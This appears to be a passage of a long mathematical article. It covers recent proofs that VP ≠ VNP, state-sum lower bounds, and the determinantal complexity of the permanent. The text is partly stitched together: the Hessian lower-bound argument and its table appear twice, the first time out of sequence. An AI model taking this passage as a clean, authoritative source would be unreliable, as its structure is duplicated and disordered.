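A proof by cases can work even if nobody knows which case holds. The permanent is VNP-complete outside characteristic 2, so it is hard if any family in VNP is hard, and each case can use a different family. In the rank case, the hard family presumably consists of state sums, since Zhou counts both papers of 23 November among the proofs that use state sums and have to control different cuts simultaneously.

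Diagonalization is a way of constructing an object that differs from everything on a list. In circuit complexity, the list can consist of all circuits up to a certain size. Consider polynomials in ten variables over the field with two elements, with degree at most 1 in each variable. Such a polynomial has 1,024 coefficients, each of them 0 or 1, so there are 2^1024 polynomials. A circuit with 50 operations chooses, for each operation, between addition and multiplication and picks two inputs from at most 61 candidates: the ten variables, the two constants and up to 49 earlier results. That makes at most (2·61²)^50 circuits, which is less than 2^650. Most of the polynomials are therefore missing from the list. Going through the polynomials in a fixed order and taking the first one that is missing gives a specific polynomial that needs more than 50 operations. (Over infinite fields there are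 infinitely many circuits, because they can contain arbitrary constants, and a comparison of dimensions replaces the count.)

Finding a hard polynomial in this way is easy in principle, but the search is enormous, and the polynomial may not belong to VNP. The usual remedy is to assume, for contradiction, that the permanent has small circuits, and to show that many other computations then become shorter too. If they become short enough, some circuit on the list computes the polynomial selected by the search, which contradicts the fact that it was chosen so that no circuit on the list computes it.

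According to Aaronson, both proofs of 23 November start with a highly nontrivial "compression" or "shortening" and finish with a diagonalization. Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow says what list the proofs diagonalize against or how the compression works. The two companies' techniques look similar to Aaronson, although OpenAI's version loses more along the way and so ends with the smaller exponent.

### One set of prices for all cuts

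Zhou's proof uses geometry to find spectral points that work for all balanced cuts at the same time, so it needs no case distinction.

The proofs build on a construction from OpenAI's manuscripts of 24 November. Given positions in Euclidean space for the legs of a tensor, the construction assigns the tensor a number P, which is the logarithm of a spectral point up to a scale factor. A label with q values that two positions share contributes d·log q to P, where d is the distance between them. The contributions of independent parts add up. Moving a leg with n values over a distance d changes P by at most d·log n. For a sum of L tensors, P is at most the largest P among them plus μ·log L, where μ measures how far the positions extend in space.

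In a state sum, each connection has two ends, one at each of the points it joins. Zhou chooses a direction for every connection and places its two ends at opposite positions, each at distance 1 from the origin. The ends are then 2 apart, so the connection contributes 2·log q to the total for the state sum. That total is 2M, where M is the sum of log q over all connections.

A tensor that has rank R across some cut A is a sum of R products. This amounts to two suppliers, one for each side of the cut, sharing a single label with R values. Each supplier produces all the ends on its side, and these then have to travel to their positions. If both suppliers are at the origin, the shared label adds nothing to the total and every end travels a distance of 1. The total is again 2M, the same as for the state sum.

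But the suppliers can lower the total by moving apart. Let a(A) be the sum of the positions of all ends on side A, each multiplied by log q. Only connections that cross the cut contribute to a(A), because when both ends of a connection are on side A, their positions are opposite and cancel. If the supplier of side A moves a small distance δ in the direction of a(A), its ends travel less, which lowers the total by about δ·|a(A)|, where |a(A)| is the length of a(A). The other supplier lowers it by the same amount by moving in the opposite direction. The suppliers are then 2δ apart, so the shared label adds 2δ·log R. If log R is smaller than |a(A)|, the tensor's total therefore falls below 2M.

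The positions of the ends are the same for every cut, and only the suppliers move. So if log R is smaller than |a(A)| for every balanced cut A, all possible terms are cheaper than the state sum, and a sum of few terms cannot reach its price. The exact inequality, with B for the smallest |a(A)| over the balanced cuts, is

log(C·(s+1)(k+1)²) ≥ B − √(M·μ·k).

The square-root term is subtracted to account for adding up as many as 2ᵏ terms. For a fixed graph, B grows in proportion to log q and the subtracted term only in proportion to √(log q), so with enough labels, circuits need about 2^B operations.

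The size of B depends on the directions. If they are all perpendicular, as in the OpenAI manuscript from which Zhou takes this placement, |a(A)| is log q times the square root of the number of crossing connections. For ten points this gives B = √24·log q, about 4.9·log q, which is useless because just reading the variables takes q^9 operations. Perpendicular directions work for sparse graphs, where each point has few connections but every balanced cut crosses many. For complete graphs, Zhou chooses the directions so that the contributions of crossing connections partly reinforce each other. Each point i gets a unit vector v(i) perpendicular to all the others, and the connection between i and j points in the direction v(i) − v(j). With a points on one side of the cut, |a(A)| becomes log q·√(k·a·(k−a)/2). For ten points and a = 4, this is √120·log q, about 10.95·log q.

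The next table gives the results for complete graphs as the number of labels q grows, ignoring lower-order factors. The number of separate products is the asymptotic rank, which Zhou shows is exactly q^(k²/4).

| Points | Variables at each point | Operations needed | Separate products needed | Labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | q^9 | at least q^10.95 | q^25 | q^45 |
| 100 | q^99 | at least q^335 | q^2,500 | q^4,950 |
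| 900 | q^899 | at least q^9,000 | q^202,500 | q^404,550 |

With 900 points, the number of operations is at least about the tenth power of the number of variables at a point. With k points, the power is about √k/3. The gap between the third and fourth columns is large partly because a circuit, unlike a sum of separate products, can reuse intermediate results, and partly because the method loses a square root by handling all cuts together.

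### From growing exponents to VP ≠ VNP

Zhou defines a worst-case exponent for tensors with k legs, each with at most n values. For high Kronecker powers of the hardest such tensor, the circuit size needed is roughly the leg size raised to this exponent. For k = 2 the exponent is 1. For k = 3 it lies between 1.154 and 1.195, and state sums on a triangle account for 9/8. For k = 4 its upper bound is slightly below 2. For general k, Zhou proves that it is at least a constant times √k and at most a constant times k/√(log k). Brand and colleagues had earlier found upper bounds proportional to k and, according to Zhou, discussed the challenge of proving that the exponent grows without limit.

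State sums on complete graphs are close to the worst case. The k-th Kronecker power of any tensor with k legs and n values per leg is a restriction of the complete-graph tensor with n² labels per connection, so the exponent for all tensors with k legs is less than twice the exponent for state sums.

The proof of Valiant's conjecture uses arbitrarily large k because the lower bound for any single k has a fixed exponent. An exponent of 1.15, for instance, still allows circuits of size N², which is polynomial. The exponent has no upper limit as k grows, so for each whole number c, one can choose a k whose exponent exceeds c, and then a q so large that every circuit for the corresponding state sum has more than Nᶜ operations, where N is its number of variables. Taking one such state sum for each c gives a single family of polynomials. This family is in VNP because each state sum is a long summation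 over a small formula, but it is not in VP because the size of its circuits eventually exceeds every fixed power of N, which proves that VP ≠ VNP over every field.

This argument doesn't show how large q must be for a given k or, therefore, how fast the bound grows. Both follow from the inequality with the deduction. For a complete graph, B is about k^(3/2)·(log q)/3, M is about k²·(log q)/2, and μ grows like √(log k). The deduction is then of order k^(3/2)·√(μ·log q), and B exceeds it once log q is larger than a constant times √(log k). With log q at that level, log N is of order k·√(log k), and the bound is 2 to a power of order k^(3/2)·√(log k). In terms of N, the power is (log N)^(3/2)/(log log N)^(1/4), which is the rate in Zhou's theorem.

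The exponents 4/3 and 5/4 can also be related to the number of legs, k. An exponent of order √k gives N^√k, which equals 2^(√k·log N). If k can grow almost like log N, as in Zhou's proof, the result is close to 2^((log N)^(3/2)). If k could grow only like (log N)^(2/3), the result would be 2^((log N)^(4/3)), and with (log N)^(1/2) it would be 2^((log N)^(5/4)). This conversion into Zhou's terms does not show how the two papers of 23 November obtain their exponents, which Aaronson and Fortnow report without a derivation.

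On this scale, OpenAI's bound of 24 November corresponds to replacing √k with nearly k. For n×n matrices, the bound has the form 2^(log n·u), where u is of order log n/(log log n)². With k ≈ log n/log log n legs, u is roughly k/log k. The bound therefore avoids almost all of the loss from k to √k that Zhou's method incurs by handling all cuts together.

### What keeps the bounds below exponential

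A state sum with k points and N variables has at most N^(k/2) labellings, since every connection belongs to two points. Adding up all the products directly therefore takes about k·N^(k/2) operations. If k is smaller than log N, this is at most about 2^((log N)²/2), so no lower bound for such a state sum can exceed quasi-polynomial size. The bound of 24 November is already close to this limit, with an exponent smaller by only a factor of order (log log n)².

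An exponential lower bound would need state sums in which k grows like a power of N. The balanced decomposition still works there, but Zhou's inequality becomes trivial. For every graph and choice of directions, B² is at most about (4/9)·M·log N, while the square of the deduction is at least 2·M·k, so the deduction is larger than B once k exceeds about (2/9)·log N. Intuitively, there are so many balanced cuts that the advantage of each term no longer guarantees anything about their sum.

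Even for small k, circuits can do better than adding up all labellings. Zhou's upper bound of order k/√(log k) uses a method that also underlies recent algorithms for satisfiability problems. The method arranges the points of a complete graph in a square grid. A connection between points in different rows and columns is a diagonal of a rectangle, and the rectangle's other diagonal crosses it. An algebraic identity replaces each crossing with a sum of pieces that take less work to separate, which reduces the combined work of separating rows and columns from 4·log q to about 2√2·log q per rectangle. The circuit then treats either whole rows or whole columns as single points, whichever takes less work, and repeats the procedure on the smaller graph.

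Each round of the construction divides the ratio of the exponent to k² by about √2. It also at least squares the number of points, k, so log k at least doubles. Zhou chooses the sizes so that log k grows by no more than a constant factor beyond this doubling. After r rounds, log k is of order 2ʳ and the ratio is of order 2^(−r/2), or 1/√(log k). The exponent for the complete graph is therefore at most of order k²/√(log k), and dividing by the k − 1 connections at each point gives a bound of order k/√(log k).

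Zhou can close the gap between √k and k/√(log k) only under a hypothesis called "no ports", which comes from one of OpenAI's manuscripts. It concerns sequences of ever-larger networks in which each point has a fixed number of connections. In Euclidean space, some of these sequences hold together tightly. If their connections are short, their points are close together on average, and the same constant works for networks of every size. This may fail in curved spaces, where the prices also exist. A family of ports would be a sequence that holds together in this way, with the same constant, in every space that carries a consistent system of prices. The hypothesis is that no such family exists. If it is true, the worst-case exponent has order k/√(log k), and Zhou's circuits are optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

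The satisfiability problem 3-SAT provides some evidence for the hypothesis. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each involving at most three of them, and the problem is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. In characteristic zero, a family of ports would lead to a 3-SAT algorithm with a running time of about 2^(n^(1−ε)) for some fixed ε > 0. Nobody has found an algorithm that fast. Recent algorithms have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had ruled out running times of 2^(εn) for arbitrarily small ε. But the best running time that Zhou cites, for instances in which the number of conditions is proportional to n, is 2^(O(n/√(log n))), which is still far slower than a family of ports would allow.

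A family of ports would thus compress computations drastically, and a diagonalization needs such compression. The hypothesis and its failure may therefore correspond to two cases like those in Fortnow's outline, which would explain how OpenAI can prove its bound of 24 November without assuming the hypothesis. Proving "no ports" would determine the exponent for each number of legs more precisely. It would not by itself give an exponential bound for the permanent, because with an exponent of order k/√(log k) and k below log N, the bound is still quasi-polynomial.

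## How large a determinant does the permanent now need?

The November 2026 bounds count the operations in a circuit, whereas the determinantal complexity of the permanent is the number of rows in the smallest matrix whose entries have degree at most 1 and whose determinant equals the permanent. For the 2×2 permanent, this number is 2. The matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d) has determinant ad + bc, which is the permanent of the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d). A 1×1 matrix is too small because its determinant has degree at most 1. For the same reason, the n×n permanent, which has degree n, needs a determinant with at least n rows.

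The permanent is zero at the n×n matrix with 1 − n in the top left corner and 1 everywhere else. For n = 3, the rows are (−2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The second derivative of the 3×3 permanent with respect to two entries in different rows and columns is the one entry that shares no row or column with either. Its other second derivatives are 0. The Hessian at this matrix is therefore a 9×9 matrix of 0s, 1s and −2s, and it has full rank 9. The Hessian of an m×m determinant has rank at most 2m wherever the determinant is zero, so writing the 3×3 permanent as an m×m determinant requires 2m ≥ 9, and m must be at least 5. For general n the rank is n², which gives m ≥ n²/2.

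| n | Lower bound n²/2 | Exact value | Grenet's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 50 | unknown | 1,023 |
| 20 | 200 | unknown | 1,048,575 |

The Hessian of the permanent has only n² rows, so its rank cannot give a lower bound above n²/2. Later work extended the bound to more settings without raising it. Jin-Yi Cai, Xi Chen and Dong Li proved a quadratic bound in every characteristic other than 2, and Landsberg, Laurent Manivel and Ressayre extended n²/2 to limits of determinants. *A Quadratic Lower Bound on Determinantal Complexity* (2026) points out that these bounds look weaker relative to the number of variables. The n×n permanent has N = n² variables, so n²/2 is only N/2. Until recently, the best bound in terms of N for any explicit polynomial was roughly 1.5N, for the sum of the N-th powers of N variables.

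### Pólya's question

In 1913 George Pólya asked whether changing the signs of some entries can turn the permanent into the determinant for matrices larger than 2 × 2, as it can for 2 × 2 matrices. Gábor Szegő showed the same year that it cannot.

Attaching a sign, +1 or −1, to each entry of a 3×3 matrix cannot turn the determinant into the permanent. Let the rows be (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i). The products aei, bfg and cdh already have the right sign in the determinant, so the signs attached to the entries in each product would have to multiply to +1. Together these three products use each of the nine entries exactly once, so all nine signs would multiply to +1. The products afh, bdi and ceg have the wrong sign, so the signs attached to the entries in each would have to multiply to −1. Together they also use each entry exactly once, so all nine signs would multiply to (−1)³ = −1,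 a contradiction.

For larger n, the same contradiction arises from the six products that take the diagonal entry in every row from the fourth on, because the signs of those diagonal entries contribute the same factor to both totals.

A single zero in the 3×3 matrix removes the obstacle. If c = 0, only four products remain, and changing the signs of b and f corrects their signs. The same method works for an n×n matrix in which every entry more than one place to the right of the diagonal is zero, if we change the signs of the entries immediately to the right of the diagonal.

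In 1961 Marvin Marcus and Henryk Minc proved that, for n ≥ 3, the n×n permanent can't be written as an n×n determinant, even if each entry can be any linear combination of the variables rather than just a variable with its sign changed.

### Grenet's construction

The permanent of an n × n matrix can be written as the determinant of a larger matrix. Applying Valiant's conversion of formulas into determinants to Ryser's formula gives a determinant with about n²·2ⁿ rows. In 2011 Bruno Grenet found one with only 2ⁿ − 1 rows. For n = 10, that is 1,023 rows instead of about 100,000.

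The construction starts with a graph whose vertices are the subsets of {1, …, n}. A path from the empty set to the full set adds one column number at a time. The edge that adds column j to a set with s elements is labeled with the matrix entry in row s + 1 and column j. Each path therefore picks one entry from every row and never uses a column twice. There is one path for each permutation, so multiplying the labels along each path and adding up the products gives the permanent.

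For n = 3 the graph has eight vertices. Merging the empty set with the full set leaves seven, and each of the other six receives a loop labelled 1. With the letters used above, the matrix of this graph is

```
  ∅  | 0  a  b  c  0  0  0 |
  1  | 0  1  0  0  e  f  0 |
  2  | 0  0  1  0  d  0  f |
  3  | 0  0  0  1  0  d  e |
 12  | i  0  0  0  1  0  0 |
 13  | h  0  0  0  0  1  0 |
 23  | g  0  0  0  0  0  1 |
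```

The columns follow the same order as the rows. The path that adds column 1, then 2, then 3 uses the entries a, e and i. It becomes a cycle through the vertices ∅, 1 and 12, and the remaining four vertices keep their loops. A cycle of length three is an even permutation, so the product aei enters the determinant with a plus sign. The same holds for the other five paths, and the determinant is

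aei + afh + bdi + bfg + cdh + ceg.

For even n the cycles are odd permutations, and changing the sign of the first row corrects this.

Jarod Alper, Tristram Bogart and Mauricio Velasco proved that size 7 is optimal for n = 3, at least over the complex numbers. Sheshadri (2026), in *The determinantal complexity of the 4 × 4 permanent is 15*, proves that Grenet's construction is optimal for n = 4 as well; the best previous lower bound was 10. Nobody knows the exact value for n ≥ 5.

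For every n, an exponential lower bound is known for representations that respect enough of the permanent's symmetry. Exchanging two columns of a matrix, for example, leaves its permanent unchanged. In Grenet's matrix, such an exchange only rearranges the subsets, and rearranging the rows and columns of the large matrix undoes it. As Sheshadri recounts, J. M. Landsberg and Nicolas Ressayre showed that 2ⁿ − 1 is the smallest possible size among representations that respect a large part of the permanent's symmetry in this way. Grenet's matrix doesn't treat rows and columns alike, because its paths go through the rows in a fixed order. The smallest representation that respects all the symmetries has size C(2n, n) − 1, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things out of 2n. For n = 3 that is 19 instead of 7. A smaller matrix without the symmetry could still exist.

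### Lower bounds before November 2026

The first lower bounds for unrestricted matrices came from singular points, the points where a polynomial and all its first derivatives are zero. The singular points of the m×m determinant are the matrices of rank at most m − 2. This set has four dimensions fewer than the space of all m×m matrices. For 4×4 matrices, it has dimension 12 out of 16, whereas the set of singular points of the 4×4 permanent has dimension only 8.

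Suppose that the permanent of X equals the determinant of M(X), an m × m matrix whose entries are affine in the entries of X. If the rank of M(X) fell to m − 2 or below for any X, the permanent would have a set of singular points at most four dimensions smaller than the whole space. For n ≥ 3 it has no such set, so M(X) always has rank at least m − 1. In 1987, Joachim von zur Gathen used this difference between the singular points of the permanent and those of the determinant to show that m must be at least about 1.07n. Other researchers soon raised this bound to about 1.41n.

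In 2004 Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre proved that m ≥ n²/2 by looking at second derivatives. The Hessian of a polynomial at a point is the matrix of all its second derivatives there. Choose a matrix X₀ with permanent 0. Then M(X₀) has determinant 0, and row and column operations can turn it into a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. If there is only one zero, in the top left corner, the second-order part of the determinant near this matrix is

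y(1,1)·(y(2,2) + … + y(m,m)) − y(1,2)·y(2,1) − … − y(1,m)·y(m,1),

where the y(i,j) are small changes to the entries. The expression consists of m products, and each adds 2 to the rank of the Hessian, which is therefore 2m. If there are two zeros, the second-order part is y(1,1)·y(2,2) − y(1,2)·y(2,1), with rank 4, and with three or more it vanishes. The entries of M(X) are affine, and substituting affine expressions cannot increase the rank. So at every zero of the permanent, its Hessian has rank at most 2m.

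The permanent has zeros where its Hessian has a much higher rank. One is the matrix with 1 − n in the top left corner and 1 everywhere else. For n = 3 its rows are (−2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The second derivative of the 3×3 permanent with respect to two entries in different rows and columns is the one entry that shares no row or column with either. The Hessian is therefore a 9×9 matrix with entries 0, 1 and −2, and it has full rank 9. So 2m ≥ 9, which means m is at least 5. For general n the rank is n², which gives m ≥ n²/2.

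| n | n²/2, rounded up | Exact value | Grenet's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 50 | unknown | 1,023 |
| 20 | 200 | unknown | 1,048,575 |

The Hessian of the permanent has only n² rows, so its rank cannot give a lower bound above n²/2. Later work extended the bound without raising it. Jin-Yi Cai, Xi Chen and Dong Li proved a quadratic bound in every characteristic other than 2, and Landsberg, Laurent Manivel and Ressayre extended n²/2 to limits of determinants. *A Quadratic Lower Bound on Determinantal Complexity* (2026) points out that such bounds look weaker when compared with the number of variables. The n×n permanent has N = n² variables, so n²/2 is only N/2. Until recently, the best bound in terms of N for any explicit polynomial was roughly 1.5N, for the sum of the N-th powers of N variables.

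An OpenAI preprint of September 2026 broke the quadratic barrier two months before the proofs of Valiant's conjecture. It gives a lower bound of order n³ over the complex numbers, or N^1.5 in terms of the number of variables N (Sheshadri, *Determinant boundaries and gaps in determinantal complexity*, 2026). According to *Conormal Lower Bounds for Determinantal Complexity* (2026), the argument takes kernel equations, which express that M(X) sends some nonzero vector to zero, simplifies them by a form of block elimination, and then counts solutions.

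Sheshadri's proof for n = 4 combines singular points with the Hessian. After row and column operations, a representation of size m has the same block form as Grenet's matrix. It has a row b and a column c, each with m − 1 entries, and a square block I − D, where the entries of b, c and D are linear. Comparing terms of equal degree shows that the products bc and bDc must vanish identically and that bD²c is the permanent. Let K be the space of 4×4 matrices on which all entries of b and c are zero. Because bc = 0, the entries of b and c contain at most m − 1 independent linear expressions between them. The 4×4 matrix has 16 variables, so 16 − dim K ≤ m − 1. Adding information from the Hessian gives

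m ≥ 17 − dim K + ρ/2,

where ρ is the rank of the permanent's Hessian at a typical point of K.

If K consists of the matrices that are zero outside one row, then dim K = 4 and ρ = 0, so the inequality gives only m ≥ 13. At size 14, the inequality leaves nine types of K, up to symmetry and limits, and Sheshadri rules out each one separately. The proof uses a computer only for finite exact calculations, such as ranks of integer matrices. The case analysis is specific to n = 4 and doesn't give a bound that grows with n.

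### From circuits to determinants

Suppose that the n×n permanent is the determinant of an m×m matrix with affine entries. The November theorems imply that m grows superpolynomially in n, because such a matrix gives a circuit for the permanent whose size is polynomial in m. Each entry is a constant plus multiples of at most n² variables, so a circuit can compute it with at most 2n² operations. Computing all m² entries takes at most 2n²m² operations, and Berkowitz's algorithm then computes the determinant with about m⁴ more. Since n ≤ m, the whole circuit has at most C·m⁴ operations for some constant C.

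If every circuit for the permanent needs at least S operations, then C·m⁴ ≥ S, and therefore

m ≥ (S/C)^(1/4).

Anthropic's theorem allows S = 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)). Taking the fourth root divides c by 4 and leaves the power 4/3 as it was. The factor involving C is a fixed number, and a slightly smaller constant in the exponent absorbs it for large n. So the determinant must have

m ≥ 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3))

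rows, a consequence that Aaronson also states. OpenAI's bound of 24 November gives, in the same way,

m ≥ 2^Ω((log n)²/(log log n)²).

Both results hold outside characteristic 2, and in characteristic 2 the second bound holds for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial.

For matrices of practical size, the older bounds are still the useful ones. If the hidden constants in the circuit bounds and the cubic bound are all 1, then after division by 4 the bound from Anthropic's theorem exceeds n³ only from about n = 2^1,728, and the 24 November bound from about n = 2^1,280. For a 10×10 matrix, the new theorems don't narrow the known range of 50 to 1,023 for the size of determinant needed.

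Converting circuits into determinants increases their size much more, so these bounds on m would not have been enough to prove VP ≠ VNP. A proof through determinants would have to show that m grows faster than n^(c·log n) for every constant c. The November proofs don't need such a strong bound on m because they bound circuit size first.

### Determinants of quasi-polynomial size

All the November bounds lie below n^(log n), so the permanent could still be written as the determinant of a matrix with n^(log n) rows. For n = 2^20, about a million, that would be 2^400 rows, compared with 2^1,048,576 − 1 in Grenet's matrix. Complexity theorists have generally expected the true size to be exponential.

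A stronger version of Valiant's conjecture, that VNP is not contained in VQP, would exclude such determinants. The class VQP contains the families of polynomially bounded degree that have circuits of quasi-polynomial size, which means at most 2^((log n)^a) operations for some fixed a and all large n. Outside characteristic 2, where the permanent is VNP-complete, the stronger conjecture means that the permanent has no circuits of quasi-polynomial size.

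The determinant is the natural yardstick here because the increase in size from converting circuits into determinants no longer matters. *Bi-polynomial rank and determinantal complexity* (2015) records the classical result that a polynomial with a circuit of s operations has determinantal complexity of order at most s^(c·log s), for some constant c. If s is 2^((log n)²), the determinant has size at most about 2^(c·(log n)⁴). For polynomials of degree n, a better conversion reduces the exponent to order (log n)³. Both sizes are quasi-polynomial. In the other direction, a determinant of quasi-polynomial size gives a circuit of roughly the fourth power of that size, which is also quasi-polynomial.

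A family has quasi-polynomial circuits exactly when it has quasi-polynomial determinants, so the circuit and determinant forms of Valiant's conjecture, which differ at polynomial size, coincide at quasi-polynomial size. Proving that VNP is not contained in VQP is equivalent to proving that, for every fixed a, the determinantal complexity of the permanent exceeds 2^((log n)^a) for infinitely many n.

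Even the case a = 2 cannot yet be proved. The bound of 24 November falls short by a factor of (log log n)² in the exponent, and removing that factor would settle only the first of infinitely many cases. For larger a, state sums would need more points than Zhou's inequality can handle.

### Have the upper bounds moved?

Grenet's graph also gives a circuit for the permanent. Computing the sum over paths one vertex at a time takes (n − 1)(2ⁿ − 1) operations. That is 14 for a 3×3 matrix, 9,207 for a 10×10 matrix and about 20 million for a 20×20 matrix, compared with about 420 million for a direct evaluation of Ryser's formula on a 20×20 matrix. The circuit uses no subtraction, and Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that no subtraction-free circuit for the permanent uses fewer multiplications. Any substantial saving therefore has to come from terms that cancel.

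*Exponential lower bound via exponential sums* (Bhattacharjee, Bläser and colleagues, 2026) describes the best known circuits for the permanent as exponential in January 2026. The counting algorithms of October and November were a reason to check whether this was still true. Zhou reports that they count the satisfying assignments of a logical formula with N variables in time 2^(O(N/√(log N))), provided that the formula's conditions have bounded length and their number is at most proportional to N. On 24 November, when these algorithms were already known, Aaronson still put the best upper bound for the permanent at about 2ⁿ.

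The new algorithms don't immediately lower the upper bound of about 2ⁿ. The n×n all-ones matrix has permanent n!, so a formula with one satisfying assignment for each permutation needs at least log(n!) variables, which is roughly n·log n. For n = 20, it needs at least 62. Even if such a formula met the other requirements, the time bound with N = n·log n would be 2^(O(n·√(log n))), which is worse than 2ⁿ. A less direct encoding might avoid this loss, but nobody has published one that does.

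Sparse matrices are an exception. Take the case of an n × n matrix of zeros and ones with at most three ones in each row and column. Each 1 gets a true-or-false variable that records whether the permutation uses it. For each row and each column, one condition requires at least one chosen entry, and up to three more forbid choosing two at once. This makes at most 3n variables and 8n conditions, and the satisfying assignments correspond exactly to the nonzero products in the permanent. The new algorithms therefore compute such permanents in time 2^(O(n/√(log n))), which grows more slowly than c^n for any fixed c > 1. The argument works for any fixed limit on the number of ones per row and column.

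A faster circuit for the full permanent would not automatically give a determinant smaller than Grenet's. If a circuit with 2^(n/2) operations existed, the standard conversion would guarantee only a determinant of size 2^(O(n·log n)), which is larger than Grenet's 2ⁿ − 1. Improving on Grenet's matrix for large n requires a saving that also works in a branching program, where each step can multiply only by an affine label.

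## Are formulas, branching programs and circuits now known to differ in power?

Formulas and branching programs convert into circuits with at most a polynomial increase in size. OpenAI's 24 November lower bound on circuit size for the permanent therefore also holds for both models, with a smaller constant in the exponent. Outside characteristic 2, the permanent is in neither VF nor VBP.

The theorem VP ≠ VNP doesn't separate VF, VBP and VP from one another, and it would still hold if all three were equal. Separating two of them requires a polynomial family that belongs to the larger class but not to the smaller one, and the permanent can't serve because it lies outside all three. Any difference in size can't be exponential, since every family in VP has formulas of size n^O(log n).

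### Matrix products and the width of a program

Branching programs multiply chains of matrices, so matrix products are the natural place to look for a difference between them and formulas. To compute one entry of the product of d matrices of size w×w, a circuit can start with a row of the first matrix and multiply it by each of the other matrices in turn. This takes about 2w²d operations, but a formula cannot do the same because it cannot reuse the intermediate rows.

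It can still avoid writing out all w^(d−1) paths. Let A be the product of the first half of the chain and B the product of the second half. The entry in row i and column j is

A(i,1)·B(1,j) + A(i,2)·B(2,j) + … + A(i,w)·B(w,j),

which uses 2w entries of products half as long. If F(d) is the number of inputs in the resulting formula, then F(d) = 2w·F(d/2) and F(1) = 1. When d is a power of 2, this gives

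F(d) = (2w)^(log d) = d^(1 + log w).

For eight 2×2 matrices, the circuit uses 39 operations, and the formula uses 63 operations and has 64 inputs. Writing out all paths takes 1,024 inputs. For 1,024 matrices of size 1,024×1,024, the circuit uses about 2^31 operations and the formula has 2^110 inputs.

Repeated halving also gives an upper bound of n^O(log n) on the determinant's formula size. One branching program for the determinant traces closed walks through the numbers 1, …, n instead of the cycles of a permutation. Each walk starts and ends at its lowest number and doesn't return to it in between, but may visit other numbers several times. The program traces the walks in increasing order of their lowest numbers, with n steps in total, and the surplus terms cancel as in Berkowitz's algorithm. It tracks only the current walk's lowest number and the current position, so each layer needs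 at most n(n+1)/2 vertices. Halving this program gives a formula with about (n² + n)^(log n) inputs, or roughly n^(2·log n). For n = 16, that is about 5.5 billion inputs, compared with 335 trillion for the definition of the determinant.

For a fixed width w, the size d^(1 + log w) is polynomial in d, so programs of constant width have polynomial-size formulas. Michael Ben-Or and Richard Cleve proved the converse for width 3, as *A Width Hierarchy of Monotone Algebraic Branching Programs* (2026) recounts. A polynomial f can be represented by a 3×3 matrix with 1s on the diagonal, f in one other position and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying the matrices for f and g adds the polynomials if they are in the same position. If f is in row 1, column 2 and g is in row 2, column 3, multiplying the matrices for f, g, −f and −g in this order leaves fg in row 1, column 3. Each multiplication in the formula uses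 both factors twice, so a formula with few levels becomes a short matrix product. Any formula of size s can first be rearranged to have only about log s levels, with a polynomial increase in size.

Width 3 thus gives exactly the power of formulas. Eric Allender and Fengming Wang showed that width 2 gives less. But Bringmann, Ikenmeyer and Zuiddam showed in *On algebraic branching programs of small width* (2017) that width 2 is enough outside characteristic 2 if the program only has to approximate the polynomial. They were working towards separating VF from VBP, which amounts to showing that programs whose width grows with n can do more than programs of width 3.

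### Three graphs for three separations

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released *Paths, trees and grids separate Valiant's hierarchy*. According to Zhou, the paper proves

VF ⊊ VBP ⊊ VNP

over every field, using state sums on the three kinds of graph in its title. Zhou gives no growth rates for these separations and doesn't list VBP ≠ VP among them. However, Zhou's own price inequality also gives VBP ≠ VP, by an argument that uses trees.

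A state sum on a path of k points, with q labels per connection, is a product of matrices with a vector at each end, so a branching program can evaluate it with q vertices per layer. In a complete binary tree, each point combines the results of two branches, which a circuit can do with about 2q³ operations per point by working from the leaves to the root. For an m×m grid, the straightforward method goes point by point and tracks about m labels at once, which takes about q^(m+2) operations per point.

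Earlier work had connected these shapes with Valiant's classes. *Conormal Lower Bounds for Determinantal Complexity* constructs a path family complete for VBP, a binary-tree family complete for VP and a grid family complete for VNP. These results hold in characteristic zero, under reductions more permissive than projections.

Related graph properties determine what symmetric circuits can compute. These are circuits whose structure stays the same when the rows and columns of the input matrix are permuted. Dawar, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Hierarchies for Symmetric Algebraic Circuits*, describe the polynomials in the symmetric versions of VF, VBP and VP as combinations of polynomials that count the ways of mapping a small pattern graph into a larger graph. The permitted patterns differ between the classes:

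- For formulas, it must be possible to dismantle the pattern in a bounded number of rounds, removing one point from each remaining piece in every round. A path of 15 points takes four rounds, and longer paths take more.
- For branching programs, it must be possible to sweep through the pattern in a single line while remembering only a bounded number of points. Paths allow this, but large binary trees do not.
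- For circuits, the sweep may branch and combine the results. Binary trees allow this, but large grids do not.

Before November, researchers had already separated these symmetric classes and the versions of VBP, VP and VNP without subtraction. Both results leave open whether unrestricted formulas could do better by using subtraction or ignoring the symmetry. On 19 November, Dawar and colleagues still described superpolynomial lower bounds for general circuits as out of reach.

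### Formulas on paths

The balanced-cut decomposition used against circuits can't show that path sums are hard for formulas, because path sums have small circuits. A lower bound for formulas needs a decomposition that relies on a formula using each intermediate result only once. Zhou mentions that OpenAI's separations rely on such model-specific decompositions but doesn't give the details. The standard decomposition for formulas works with the price argument as follows.

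Suppose a formula has s inputs and degree k, and every intermediate result has terms of only one degree. Some part g of the formula then has degree between k/3 and 2k/3. Since g occurs only once, the formula equals g·h + r, where r is what remains when g is replaced by 0. Together, g and r contain at most s inputs, so the same step can be repeated on both and the total number of products never exceeds s. Each round reduces the degree of g by at most a factor of three, so every final product has at least about log k/log 3 factors. In a circuit, however, many products can share the same g, and each further round can multiply the number of products by s.

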